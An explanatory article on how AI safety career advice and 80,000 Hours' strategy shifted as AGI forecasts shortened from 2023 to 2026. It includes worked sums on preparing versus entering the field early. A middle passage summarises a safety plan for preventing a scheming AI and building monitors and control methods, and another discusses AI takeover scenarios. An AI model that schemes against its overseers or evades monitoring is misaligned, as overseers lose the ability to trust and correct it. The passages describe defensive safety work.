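# How AI safety career advice changed as AGI forecasts shortened, from 2023 to 2026

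## The advisers, the training programmes and their advice in 2023

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, study what goes on inside them, and look for ways to stop them pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Others work on law, policy and industry standards. In 2023 hardly any universities taught the subject, and most newcomers came from other fields, such as software, physics or mathematics. A few nonprofit organisations advised them on what to learn, where to apply and how long to prepare.

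That last piece of advice depends partly on a forecast. Someone who expects machines to match human abilities in 2060 has time for a doctorate first, but someone who expects it in 2028 may not. Between 2023 and 2026 many published forecasts moved to earlier dates, and in 2025 one of these organisations, 80,000 Hours, decided to concentrate on the arrival of such machines. Funding, demand from employers and the size of the field also changed in those years, so a change in the advice is not by itself evidence that a forecast caused it.

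### Three organisations

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people who want their careers to do a lot of good, many of them students or in their first years of work. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It publishes articles, a podcast and a job board, and its advisers hold free one-to-one calls where they can introduce people to researchers, employers or funders. In 2023 it relaunched its general career guide and, according to *EA organization updates September 2023*, posted free copies to anyone who asked. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation.

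BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, started in Cambridge in August 2022 and later moved to London. Its team had earlier run AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course, and a sister course on alternative proteins. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact described its audience as people who already had useful skills and wanted support to take "the career-switching leap". Students spend about five hours a week for two or three months reading a set curriculum and meeting in small groups with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact said it made the courses part-time because it expected the most able people to have demanding jobs already. Looking back on 2023, it counted over 2,000 people who had finished its AI safety courses since 2022, whether or not they went on to work in the field. In 2023 it also ran a pilot course on pandemics for 100 professionals.

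MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, earlier SERI MATS) takes people closer to research through fellowships, fixed-term placements in which newcomers do supervised work. Soroush Pour interviewed its co-director, Ryan Kidd, in October 2023 and summed up the offer as mentorship, technical seminars and connections for new researchers. Kidd himself had come from physics, in which he had a doctorate. *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher w/ Ryan Kidd* lists three organisations under the work of past scholars, namely Leap Labs, Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception.

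A software engineer in 2023 could use all three. She might read an 80,000 Hours article, book a call with an adviser, take a BlueDot course in the evenings while keeping her job, and then apply to MATS to test whether she could do research under a mentor. Some of these steps were explicitly linked. 80,000 Hours pointed newcomers to MATS, Pour's notes on the MATS interview linked to BlueDot's course, and BlueDot worked with recruiters at partner organisations to identify promising graduates. Nobody had to follow this sequence, and a strong enough engineer could skip it and apply for a job.

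### What a forecast of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Other definitions exist, and the choice of definition can change a forecast date by decades. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. A short timeline is a forecast with a substantial probability of AGI within about five years.

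People usually quote an AGI timeline as a single year, the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median alone omits most of what a person planning a career needs to know. If two forecasters both name 2040, but one sees a 3% chance of AGI before 2030 and the other a 25% chance, they will disagree about whether a five-year degree started in 2025 carries a serious risk of ending too late. The later years matter too, because a forecaster with a near median can still think there is a fair chance that AGI takes until the second half of the century.

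A large survey shows both problems. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027, about four years away, and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace's team also asked when machines could fully automate every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. The 50% date for that was 2116, so a year quoted without its question tells readers very little.

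With a fixed question, the movement over time is easier to read. Two published series cover the years before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy:

- In 2020 the median on Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of volunteers, put the first general AI system about fifty years away.
- In 2022 the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060.
- In 2023 the same survey question produced 2047, thirteen years earlier after a single year.
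- In December 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031.

The Metaculus figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 review by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Both series measure only opinion. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and their question sets an odd test, which includes directing a robot to assemble a model car. AI researchers are experts in building the systems but not necessarily in forecasting, and the gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that many had no settled view. Still, the two groups differ in makeup, and both moved the same way. The size of the move is much less certain than its direction, since one group's forecast moved by about four decades and the other's by thirteen years.

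### The 2023 career review

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, before these forecasts. *EA organization updates July 2023*, a monthly round-up in which organisations report their own news, lists seven new items from 80,000 Hours: two podcast interviews, a profile of great power conflict, a post on coping with rejection, and three career reviews. Both interviews and all three reviews were about AI, which fits the ranking, though one month is weak evidence. AI's place in the ranking later changed much less than how urgently 80,000 Hours spoke about AI and how far it concentrated on it.

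One of those three reviews, by Benjamin Hilton (2023), makes a good baseline because it set out in detail how to enter technical research. Its date comes from the round-up posted on 17 July 2023. Hilton also read the review aloud for *Career review*, an audio version released that December.

He estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or its future), with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. The *AI safety technical research career review* also warned that jobs were hard to get, which it attributed to a shortage of managers. The field could therefore need more people and still turn many applicants away, and faster training alone would not fix that.

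The first requirement was a quantitative background, and most roles also required programming. A degree in computer science or machine learning (ML) was not essential. Other preparation depended on the kind of work. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI systems, while theoretical researchers reason mathematically about future ones. Either kind of researcher could aim to be a contributor, who carries out research, or a lead, who proposes projects and sets direction. Hilton thought lead roles probably had more impact in general, but he put more weight on personal fit.

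He gave readers concrete ways to test that fit, several of them from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team wanted to interview engineers who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic looked for people who, given a few weeks, could add a complicated feature to one of the main ML libraries or repair a severe fault in it. For theory, a decent sign was that the reader could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Because these tests measured skill rather than years of experience, a strong candidate could pass them early, though most readers would have had to work up to them.

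Advisers call this preparation career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person achieve more later. Hilton expected most people to need some of it before reaching a high-impact role, and he described several ways to build it.

| Route | Whom it suited | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a job directly | Strong software engineers, even without an ML background | No further preparation |
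| Move over from another quantitative field | "Exceptionally talented" people | Sometimes less than a year |
| Work as a software or ML engineer first | Future contributors, and some future leads | No set figure, but building up skills could take several years |
| Take a PhD | Future leads above all | Four to six years, and for some a year or two as a research assistant beforehand |
| Join a training programme such as MATS, or follow a specialist course | People new to safety research | No figure given |

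An engineer might start at once, while a student who wanted to lead research could spend eight years preparing, including the assistantship. The engineering route could also be slow. The advice was to get a job at a large technology company or a promising startup, become very good at software, and then move to a leading AI lab to learn ML engineering. Short programmes were already among the options listed in 2023.

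Fast routes into AI safety were not a new idea in 2023. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode, *PhD or programming?*, about fast paths into the field for ML engineers. *AI Safety researcher career review*, posted in November 2021, told would-be engineers that they did not need a doctorate and could take a master's degree or train in industry. Both came before the steepest fall in the forecasts, so advice to skip the PhD cannot be attributed simply to short timelines, and much of it came from the nature of engineering work.

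Hilton did address timelines directly, under a heading that said whether to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". He thought it plausible that AI which could transform society would arrive by the end of the 2030s. This claim is looser than any in the surveys, because it gives no probability and concerns transformative AI, which is not the same as AGI. He granted that, all else equal, the possibility favoured having an impact right away over five or more years of study, but he gave reasons for not letting it decide the matter.

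Hilton first argued that the benefit of choosing the right path would usually outweigh the loss from a delay, because roles differ enormously in how much good they do and people differ in how well they suit them. His most important reason was that a PhD is not purely a delay, since a student with a good supervisor and topic can do useful safety work along the way, and the first couple of years of any career are largely spent learning. Students could also drop out relatively easily if new evidence suggested they had less time than expected.

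80,000 Hours added that its uncertainty about dates reduced the expected loss from delay. This is the weakest of the reasons, because a spread-out forecast puts some of the probability before the end of a degree as well as a good part after it, and which matters more depends on the shape of the forecast. The argument from fit is stronger, but it also requires weighing the gain from a better path against the loss from a later start, and Hilton did not quantify either.

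His conclusion fitted his own date comfortably, since a student who began a PhD in the autumn of 2023 would finish between 2027 and 2029, ten years or more before the end of the 2030s. If only the date changed, to 2030, the same degree would take up most of the time available. 80,000 Hours updated the review in 2024, and the version now on its website, *AI safety technical research*, still includes the passage, with the end of the 2030s as the date.

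## Why a shorter forecast favours starting work sooner

Hilton's advice on the PhD turned on a trade between a better path and a later start, and he put no numbers on either side. A short sum can do that. For each date on which AGI might arrive, multiply the probability of that date by the useful work a person would finish before it, and multiply again by the leverage of that work. Leverage means how much a unit of work changes the outcome if AGI does arrive on that date. Then add up the results:

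Score = sum over dates of (probability × work finished by then × leverage)

Only work done before AGI arrives counts in this argument. People may well have useful work to do afterwards, but the usual assumption is that by then others will have made the big decisions, or AI systems will be doing the research.

### A worked example

A hypothetical engineer is choosing between two plans. She can start in AI safety now and do 1 unit of useful work a year, or she can prepare for four years, doing no useful work in that time, and then do 3 units a year. She puts a 50% chance on AGI arriving 4 years from now, 30% on 8 years and 20% on 20 years. The example assumes for now that a unit of work has the same impact in every case.

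| AGI arrives after | Probability | Units done, direct entry | Units done, preparation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| 8 years | 30% | 8 | 12 |
| 20 years | 20% | 20 | 48 |
| Probability-weighted total | | 8.4 | 13.2 |

The last row weights each figure by its probability, so direct entry scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.4. Preparation scores 13.2, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive just as she finishes preparing, in which case preparation would score zero. Almost three-quarters of its score, 9.6 units, comes from the 20-year case, the least likely of the three.

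Changing the forecast alone reverses the result only if she is very confident in year 4. If she keeps the other two dates in the same proportion to each other, direct entry comes out ahead only when year 4 gets more than about 77% of the probability. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, about four years off, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

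Leverage can reverse the result even if the forecast stays the same. If a unit of work in the 4-year case is worth L times as much as a unit in the other two cases, direct entry scores 2L + 6.4. Preparation still scores 13.2, because she has no finished work in the 4-year case. Direct entry therefore scores higher when L is greater than 3.4.

That threshold depends heavily on how much her work matters in the later years. Suppose that in the 20-year case nothing she does after year 12 matters, perhaps because the field has grown so large that one more person adds little. Direct entry falls to 2L + 4.8 and preparation to 8.4, so the threshold drops to 1.8. Two advisers who share a forecast and agree on how a doctorate affects someone's output could therefore still give opposite advice, if only one of them expects her work to stay equally useful for all twenty years.

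Spreading the forecast over every year, rather than three dates, gives a more general rule. Suppose the chance of AGI is the same every year, leverage is constant and nobody retires. Each year of waiting then reduces what she can expect to achieve by a fixed percentage, and waiting as long as the median halves it. Four years of preparation is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies her yearly output by at least 2^(4/m), where m is the number of years to the median. With the AI Impacts survey's 2023 median of 2047, preparation must raise her output by about 12%. With the Metaculus median of December 2024, which was 2031, it must raise her output by nearly 60%. If the median were two years away, her output would have to quadruple.

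A shorter forecast favours starting sooner because preparation must improve someone's work by more to justify the time it takes. Under most published forecasts that improvement is still achievable, as a good doctorate might well add 60% to what someone can do. The case for skipping preparation therefore relies on leverage.

### Why early work might count for more

The most common argument, made by 80,000 Hours in *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, is that relatively few people are working on these risks, so someone who can help probably should. If AGI comes in four years, the field will have had little time to grow, so each person in it will do a larger share of the work than they would in the bigger field of twenty years from now. Governments will also have had less time to react. Many people add that AI is more likely to escape human control if it arrives early,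 which leaves more risk for a safety researcher to remove. These arguments all put L above 1, but any estimate of how far above is a guess.

80,000 Hours wrote of a "window of opportunity" before governments and companies settle laws and norms, by which it meant the next few years, whatever date AGI arrives. If that is right, early work is worth more in all three rows of the table. In the example, direct entry then comes out ahead if work in the first four years counts for more than 2.2 times as much as later work. A multiple of 2.2 is easier to believe than 3.4, and the argument does not depend on AGI coming soon, though it does assume that the rules will be hard to change once made.

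If AI systems come to do most safety research, a human researcher's later years will contribute little, however well trained she is. That could happen by year 12 even in a slow scenario where AGI takes until year 20, which is one reason to cap the years counted in the long case.

Another argument is that work for a near deadline should come first, because people can still do the work for a distant deadline later if AGI turns out to be far off. This is a good reason to postpone tasks that someone can pick up at any time, such as writing a policy brief. The argument is poor for tasks that consist mostly of waiting, such as training students or building an institution, because starting them five years later delays the results by five years.

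### One researcher's plan for 2027

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tried to outline a safety plan for a scenario in which AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. He thought this plausible, and asked people who expected it later to treat it as at least 10% likely, which would be enough to warrant a plan. He imagined an AI company that had agreed to do whatever he proposed, as long as the total delay was no more than three months.

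With so little time, he cut the aims to two: preventing anyone from stealing the company's model, and ensuring that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not scheming, meaning that it was not secretly pursuing goals of its own. After that, AI would do much of the research. He hoped it would complete roughly a century of human safety work in less than a year.

He gave top priority to work that people could start immediately. He wanted labs to keep their models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what the models were doing, and to monitor it. He also wanted control methods that would work even if a model were scheming and its reasoning were unreadable. He thought every lab should have a full team dedicated to building monitors, a simple approach that he believed nobody had tried very hard to make work. He gave lower priority to basic research, including most study of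 how models work internally, because he considered it too risky to settle the fundamentals first with two or three years left. He expected labs to have to prioritise among security measures too, since he thought they could not carry out the strictest published recommendations in that time.

Much of the top layer is engineering, and a strong programmer could plausibly contribute to it within months. A student starting a doctorate in 2025 would still be a student when the plan ended. Hobbhahn's post shows better than the arithmetic does why some researchers came to feel that long preparation was irrelevant, and how much they were assuming. He assumed that no company would stop racing and that most alignment methods would see no breakthrough. Readers objected that he had left out governments, and that a plan built around persuading them would have required quite different work. Another reader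 questioned his claim that failure on any top priority would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

### Forethought's doubts about leverage

A year later, the research organisation Forethought published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it called a rough note. The note disputed the idea that near dates automatically deserve more weight. It compared only the leverage of each scenario, setting aside how probable each was. Unlike most AGI forecasts, its scenarios are dated by when AI research and development is fully automated. The dates are the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, so the shortest scenario was less than two years away when the note appeared.

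Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and probably more dangerous, but it weighs this against the growth of the field. It puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by between two and six. People would also understand the problem better by then. But governments and others would have had time to take up the work, so there might be fewer good things left for the larger field to do.

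The more original part of the note separates two kinds of achievement. One is to make an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, less likely. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Forethought calls these takeover impact and trajectory impact, and each is a product of two terms:

- Takeover impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
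- Trajectory impact = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × probability that there is none

Most arguments about leverage consider only how much a person can reduce the probability of AI takeover. But if preventing a takeover in 2027 just leaves a dictator in control of the world, that reduction is worth less than the same reduction in a calmer scenario.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated that value for the three dates. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, ending up with people in charge whose values are good enough, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Mia's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. For 2035 she had 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, or 0.27. Will was far gloomier, with 0.044 and 0.068, mostly because he gave good-enough values only a 16% chance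 in 2027. Despite that gap they agree on the direction, since the 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one on Mia's numbers and 54% more on Will's. Both rated 2045 below 2035, chiefly because they expected China to have more influence by then. (Mia's printed figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, where the note has 0.14, so her drop after 2035 should be somewhat smaller.)

Someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in a 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 scenario, or 30–50% more, for the near date to offer more leverage. Forethought finds it plausible that some people can do this, namely researchers and policymakers who already know the field's problems, arguments and organisations well and can start straight away.

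Some of its other conclusions favour planning for later dates. Funders should look nearer to 2035, because in a short scenario skilled people are scarce and tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a hurry. A slower scenario might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for AI researchers working under human control. People trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should tentatively aim at 2045, because a takeover is more likely to be avoided in that scenario. If the date is 2027, outreach to school and university students loses much of its value, as does backing junior politicians who might rise later, while detailed plans for using existing safety techniques become more valuable.

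Forethought admits that its numbers are unreliable, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short scenario first. The numbers also settle little for the invented engineer. If her three dates loosely represent 2027, 2035 and 2045, and each row is scaled by Forethought's value for the future, Mia's figures lower the threshold for direct entry from 3.4 to about 2.6, while Will's raise it to about 3.7. The structure of the argument is more reliable than the estimates, because working out the leverage of preventing a takeover requires some view of what comes next.

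The most awkward detail for career advice is that the exemption goes to high-context people who can start straight away, and they have mostly finished preparing. A newcomer who read the note in January 2026 and needed a year to become useful would have had about eleven months left in the short scenario. Believing the same forecast does not give a beginner the leverage that an experienced researcher has in that scenario.

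### Spreading people across the dates

The calculation so far covers only one person's choice. If a hundred engineers in the same position each did it assuming equal leverage, all of them would choose to prepare. If AGI then arrived after four years, which each of them thought as likely as not, none of them would have done any safety work. The first to switch to direct entry would have very high leverage in that case, surely above 3.4. As others followed her, the leverage would fall. The group would do best to keep switching people to direct entry until the gain from one more no longer outweighed the loss of a well-prepared colleague later. If everyone had chosen direct entry, the same reasoning would favour switching some of them to preparation.

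Ord argues for such a spread in *Broad Timelines*. He says that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast, and that even those with early medians give wide ranges. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Planning only for the most likely period would leave people unprepared for an early arrival and forgo the opportunities of a late one.

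Ord's main example is a book, for which he allows about five years from planning to real influence. He sees roughly a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also lists a PhD, a new organisation, a research field and a major career change as slow to produce results. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be the best after allowing for timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

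The 80% figure accounts only for the chance of finishing too late. It doesn't account for the possibility that direct work is worth more now, while the field is more neglected, than it will be later. Ord concedes that this second effect is sometimes the larger of the two. His book and the engineer's doctorate both carry these risks, and the benefit of each has to be large enough to outweigh both effects.

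Ord was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026. He granted that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it aims at the period when society is least prepared. But he disagreed with telling everyone to stick to projects that show results almost at once. The chance that AGI arrives early might cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, but the project could still be much better than a quick one if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. He also thinks people confuse regret with error. Someone whose project AGI makes pointless in its fourth year will feel foolish, but her decision may have been right given what she knew. The engineer who prepares is in the same position, with an even chance of scoring zero but a higher expected score.

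He recommends that people specialise. Those well placed to achieve something now should carry on, those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up, and the community should check that someone is preparing for each plausible AGI date. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* takes a similar approach, with three scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

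It is harder to say whether the field already leans too far towards short timelines. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk have gone past hedging against AGI arriving early and started betting on it, though he admits that nobody can easily see how the field's work is divided overall. He thinks governments make a larger mistake in the opposite direction. Some readers of his essay doubted that the field is betting on short timelines, because much of the research on problems other than alignment would come too late if timelines were short.

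The best reply to Ord is that work aimed at 2028 usually keeps much of its value if AGI arrives in 2038 instead, because the monitoring tools would still exist and the people who built them would have ten more years of experience. By contrast, a ten-year project may be worth almost nothing if AGI arrives in its second year. Forethought doubts short timelines but agrees that direct work for a near date builds a research community that could later turn to other problems. It adds that some slow work has to start now to be ready at all.

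Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* takes a position between the two. Delaney agrees with Ord about broad timelines but finds the reasons for favouring near dates slightly stronger. He suggests perhaps planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives AGI a 30% chance of having arrived. For the invented engineer that is year 4, and if she planned only for that year, she would start work immediately. If everyone followed this rule, the crowding problem would return. Delaney avoids this by making exceptions based on people's positions, so that staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, while school pupils should look further ahead.

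In a 2014 essay that underlies this disagreement, Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. He argued that some work is better done late, because people closer to a danger can see it more clearly. Other work is better done early, including choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities, enlarging the field, and anything that requires a long sequence of steps. He recommended more of that groundwork "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. Someone who believes AGI is close can accept his whole analysis and conclude that the time for groundwork is over.

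### What the calculation leaves out

The example uses the same outputs, 1 and 3 units a year, for everyone, but real people's output varies widely. If preparation raised the engineer's output to 2 units a year instead of 3, preparation would score 8.8 against 8.4 for direct entry, which is nearly equal. If she produced half a unit a year of useful research while studying, as Hilton thought a PhD student with a good supervisor and topic might, L would have to exceed 7.8 for direct entry to score higher. The details of one person's course of study can therefore affect the answer more than changing a forecast by several years. *Policy career planning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises newcomers to look closely at people who had unusual impact within one or two years of starting policy work, but to remember that they differ from those people.

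In the example, she also works at a steady rate for up to twenty years without tiring, which is a lot to expect of someone who took the job because she thought only four years were left. If she entered directly and burned out after five years, her score would fall from 8.4 to 4.5. Ord compares the situation to a race that may be a sprint or a marathon, with no way of telling which. This uncertainty matters for pace as well as for the choice of project, since someone who works too hard early on may, if the timeline turns out to be long, have little energy left for the years in which she could have done the most.

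The sum also treats the decision as final. Suppose the engineer enters directly, works for four years and, if AGI has not arrived, takes her four years of preparation then. At equal leverage this plan scores 11.2, well above direct entry alone and not far below preparing first. It beats preparing first once L exceeds 2. These figures probably understate the advantage of starting early, because she would learn something in four years on the job. As Hilton pointed out, someone who starts a doctorate can also leave it for work.

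However, the example leaves out the financial cost of changing course. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats a move into the field as a gamble for Alice, a fictional senior software engineer in her mid-thirties with six months of savings. She loses income and momentum each month she is out of work. She already gives about 10% of her income to effective charities, so they may lose donations if the move fails. The essay also considers the harm to the field when people misjudge their chances, because their attempts to enter can waste effort rather than just shift an opportunity from one applicant to another. A hundred engineers who enter directly will not produce a hundred units a year if the field has only thirty places.

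## 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AGI

In a 20 March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked AI as the top problem for nine years. The organization now had to decide how much of its other work to give up, since every article or interview on another subject used staff time that could have gone to AI.

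### What 80,000 Hours announced

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the decision. First, AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Second, people still had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. Third, 80,000 Hours could help more people use that chance if it learned to work faster.

Only the first of these is a forecast. 80,000 Hours defended it briefly in the post, citing Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of the limits on AI growth, the views of people inside AI companies, and a review of the arguments by another group, Convergence Analysis. One reader objected that an AI system could satisfy the Metaculus question without being able to do any task that takes days or weeks. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said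 he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, staff mostly used a definition of AGI from Google DeepMind. Bowerman also thought AI might become strategically important before it met that definition, for example by automating AI research.

In April, 80,000 Hours posted a version on its own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which replaced the list of evidence with a link to a full article on the forecast. After January 2026, staff changed "by 2030" there to "within the next decade".

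The plan had four goals for 2025:

- Staff would spend more time studying the largest risks from advanced AI and ways to reduce them.
- The website, podcast and a new video team would explain those risks and how people could help.
- Headhunters, advisers and the job board would put more people in touch with important jobs, partly by approaching promising candidates directly.
- The organisation would move faster, automate where it could, and hire more people to produce content.

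The effect on each service depended on what it cost to keep covering other problems. A writer who spends a month on malaria cannot spend it on AI, whereas an extra vacancy on a job board takes little time. In the announcement and the comments below it, staff described these changes:

| Service | What would change | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Almost no new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI | Existing articles, with less promotion |
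| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI over the next two years | Occasional episodes on other problems |
| Job board | A higher bar for jobs unrelated to AI, and less time spent finding them | Some listings in global health, animal welfare and climate |
| Advising | Little, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk | Free one-to-one calls |
| Career guide | No immediate change | The guide itself, and a plan to publish it as a book |

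80,000 Hours made its deepest cut to research on careers unrelated to AI, saying it would do little or none. Its podcast also changed a great deal. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, said that only about 12 of the 38 episodes in 2024 were about AI. If 80% of the same number of episodes were about AI, about 8 would cover other topics, down from 26.

Pandemic preparedness and nuclear security did not necessarily count as "unrelated to AI", because staff planned to ask how much a piece of work would help AI go well, not how much it was about AI. When a critic argued that nobody could build AGI safely and that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop it, a staff member replied that the plan included working out how a long pause might function, but expected that trying to get the whole world to stop would be a bad strategy. The organisation also said that it did not think everyone who wanted to do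 the most good should work on AI.

### Steps before the announcement

Chana Messinger, who had become head of video the month before, wrote in the comments that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the shift for more than a year. She had not taken part in the decision, but if she was right, the discussion began before March 2024.

Several events fit her account. On 24 June 2023 Koehler, who led the website team, posted a list of considerations about focusing resources on particular fields rather than on effective altruism itself. The same year 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of candidates. It had paused the service in January 2021, when early data suggested that advising was better value. In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it brought the service back because staff knew more potential candidates, there were more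 jobs to fill, and AI that could transform society seemed more likely to come soon, which made services with quick results more attractive.

Wiblin (2024) reported in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* that a selection committee had chosen Bowerman in January 2024. Brenton Mayer had been interim CEO since late 2022, following the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours later wrote that the interim period had made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that Bowerman's appointment gave it the stability to develop a strategy. The shift to AGI may have come in 2025 rather than 2023 partly because nobody was in a position to make it earlier.

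None of this evidence records a discussion of the strategy itself, and the work published in 2024 gives little sign of one. Two-thirds of that year's podcast episodes were on other subjects, and staff spent time updating articles on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

Other changes in these years had causes unrelated to AGI forecasts. 80,000 Hours decided to start a video team in mid-2024, after some of its earlier marketing videos had succeeded and audiences had generally moved from text to video. On 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement, it separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures, to gain legal, financial and reputational independence. It also cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year, because it concluded from its analysis that paid advertising was an expensive way to reach the most promising people.

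### What it did in 2025 and 2026

Video grew fastest. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The film had nearly two million views in a week and 5.1 million by the September review. By then, people had spent more than twice as many hours on the organisation's content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. A second film, about an incident with the chatbot Grok, drew over three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the rest of 2025.

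The video team planned to reach large audiences, but its stated aims also included getting people to change careers, which views do not measure. The team had not yet chosen its measures of success when 80,000 Hours published the review. Staff also suspected that people who found the podcast on YouTube were less engaged than those who listened elsewhere.

The website followed the announced plan closely. Writers added a section on AI, with new articles on the misuse of AI, on small groups using it to seize power, and on people gradually losing influence to it. The podcast still covered some topics other than AI. *EA Organization Updates* (2025), a round-up published that July, lists an interview on the decline of American hegemony. In February 2026, the podcast recorded another on peace terms for Ukraine. 80,000 Hours did not report in either of its reviews whether it had reached the 80% share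 for AI.

Individual advice did not expand in the same way. Applications for calls rose from 7,949 in 2023 to 9,444 in 2024, while the number of calls fell from 1,507 to 1,317. In 2025 the advisers raised their bar for accepting applicants, which reduced calls by about a fifth, and began inviting people who could contribute to AI safety soon. At the start of 2026, the four advisers planned about 300 calls for the quarter, or about 1,200 a year. The main constraint was a shortage of advisers, so people turned down for a call in 2025 may have been rejected as much because of limited staff as because of the new focus.

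Headhunting came closest to delivering the promised speed. A search had taken a member of staff two to five hours, but took as little as five minutes once a language model produced the list of candidates and a person checked it. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, against a previous record of 47, and could then run more searches than there were suitable jobs. Staff knew of 24 placements in which the 491 searches since 2023 had made some difference, about one for every twenty searches, although recent searches had had little time to lead to a hire. By the end of the year, the team was moving effort back to searches led by people with help from AI, because it had decided that a few excellent lists for leading organisations were worth more than many good ones.

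The job board still placed people, but the number of weaker candidates had also risen since 2024. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 placements it had not known about. Among the 45 employers whose answers it could use, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. The survey does not show how many of the people placed would have found the same job anyway.

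80,000 Hours reached 50 staff in early 2026, up from about 37 full-time equivalents in 2024, though the two figures count staff slightly differently. Operations was the largest team, with 15 people, partly because 80,000 Hours now had to do its own finance and personnel work. Advising, headhunting and the job board had 12 people between them, and the podcast, videos, website and marketing had 20. In May 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler 2026) advertised eight more positions and named staff capacity as one of the biggest bottlenecks.

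80,000 Hours kept its career guide but put more emphasis on AI. Penguin Random House was to publish the new edition in late May 2026, with added chapters on how AI affects the job market and why 80,000 Hours considers AI the most pressing issue.

It is harder to establish whether all this was better than the old approach. In September 2025 the organisation judged that the change had gone well internally, with more energy among staff and new priorities in every team. It admitted that keeping the review short had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been, and it chose to leave out opinionated reflections. Six months was also too soon to see many career changes. Neither the September review nor the update on the second half of 2025, the latest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*, compares the strategy with what the organisation might have achieved by covering more problems.

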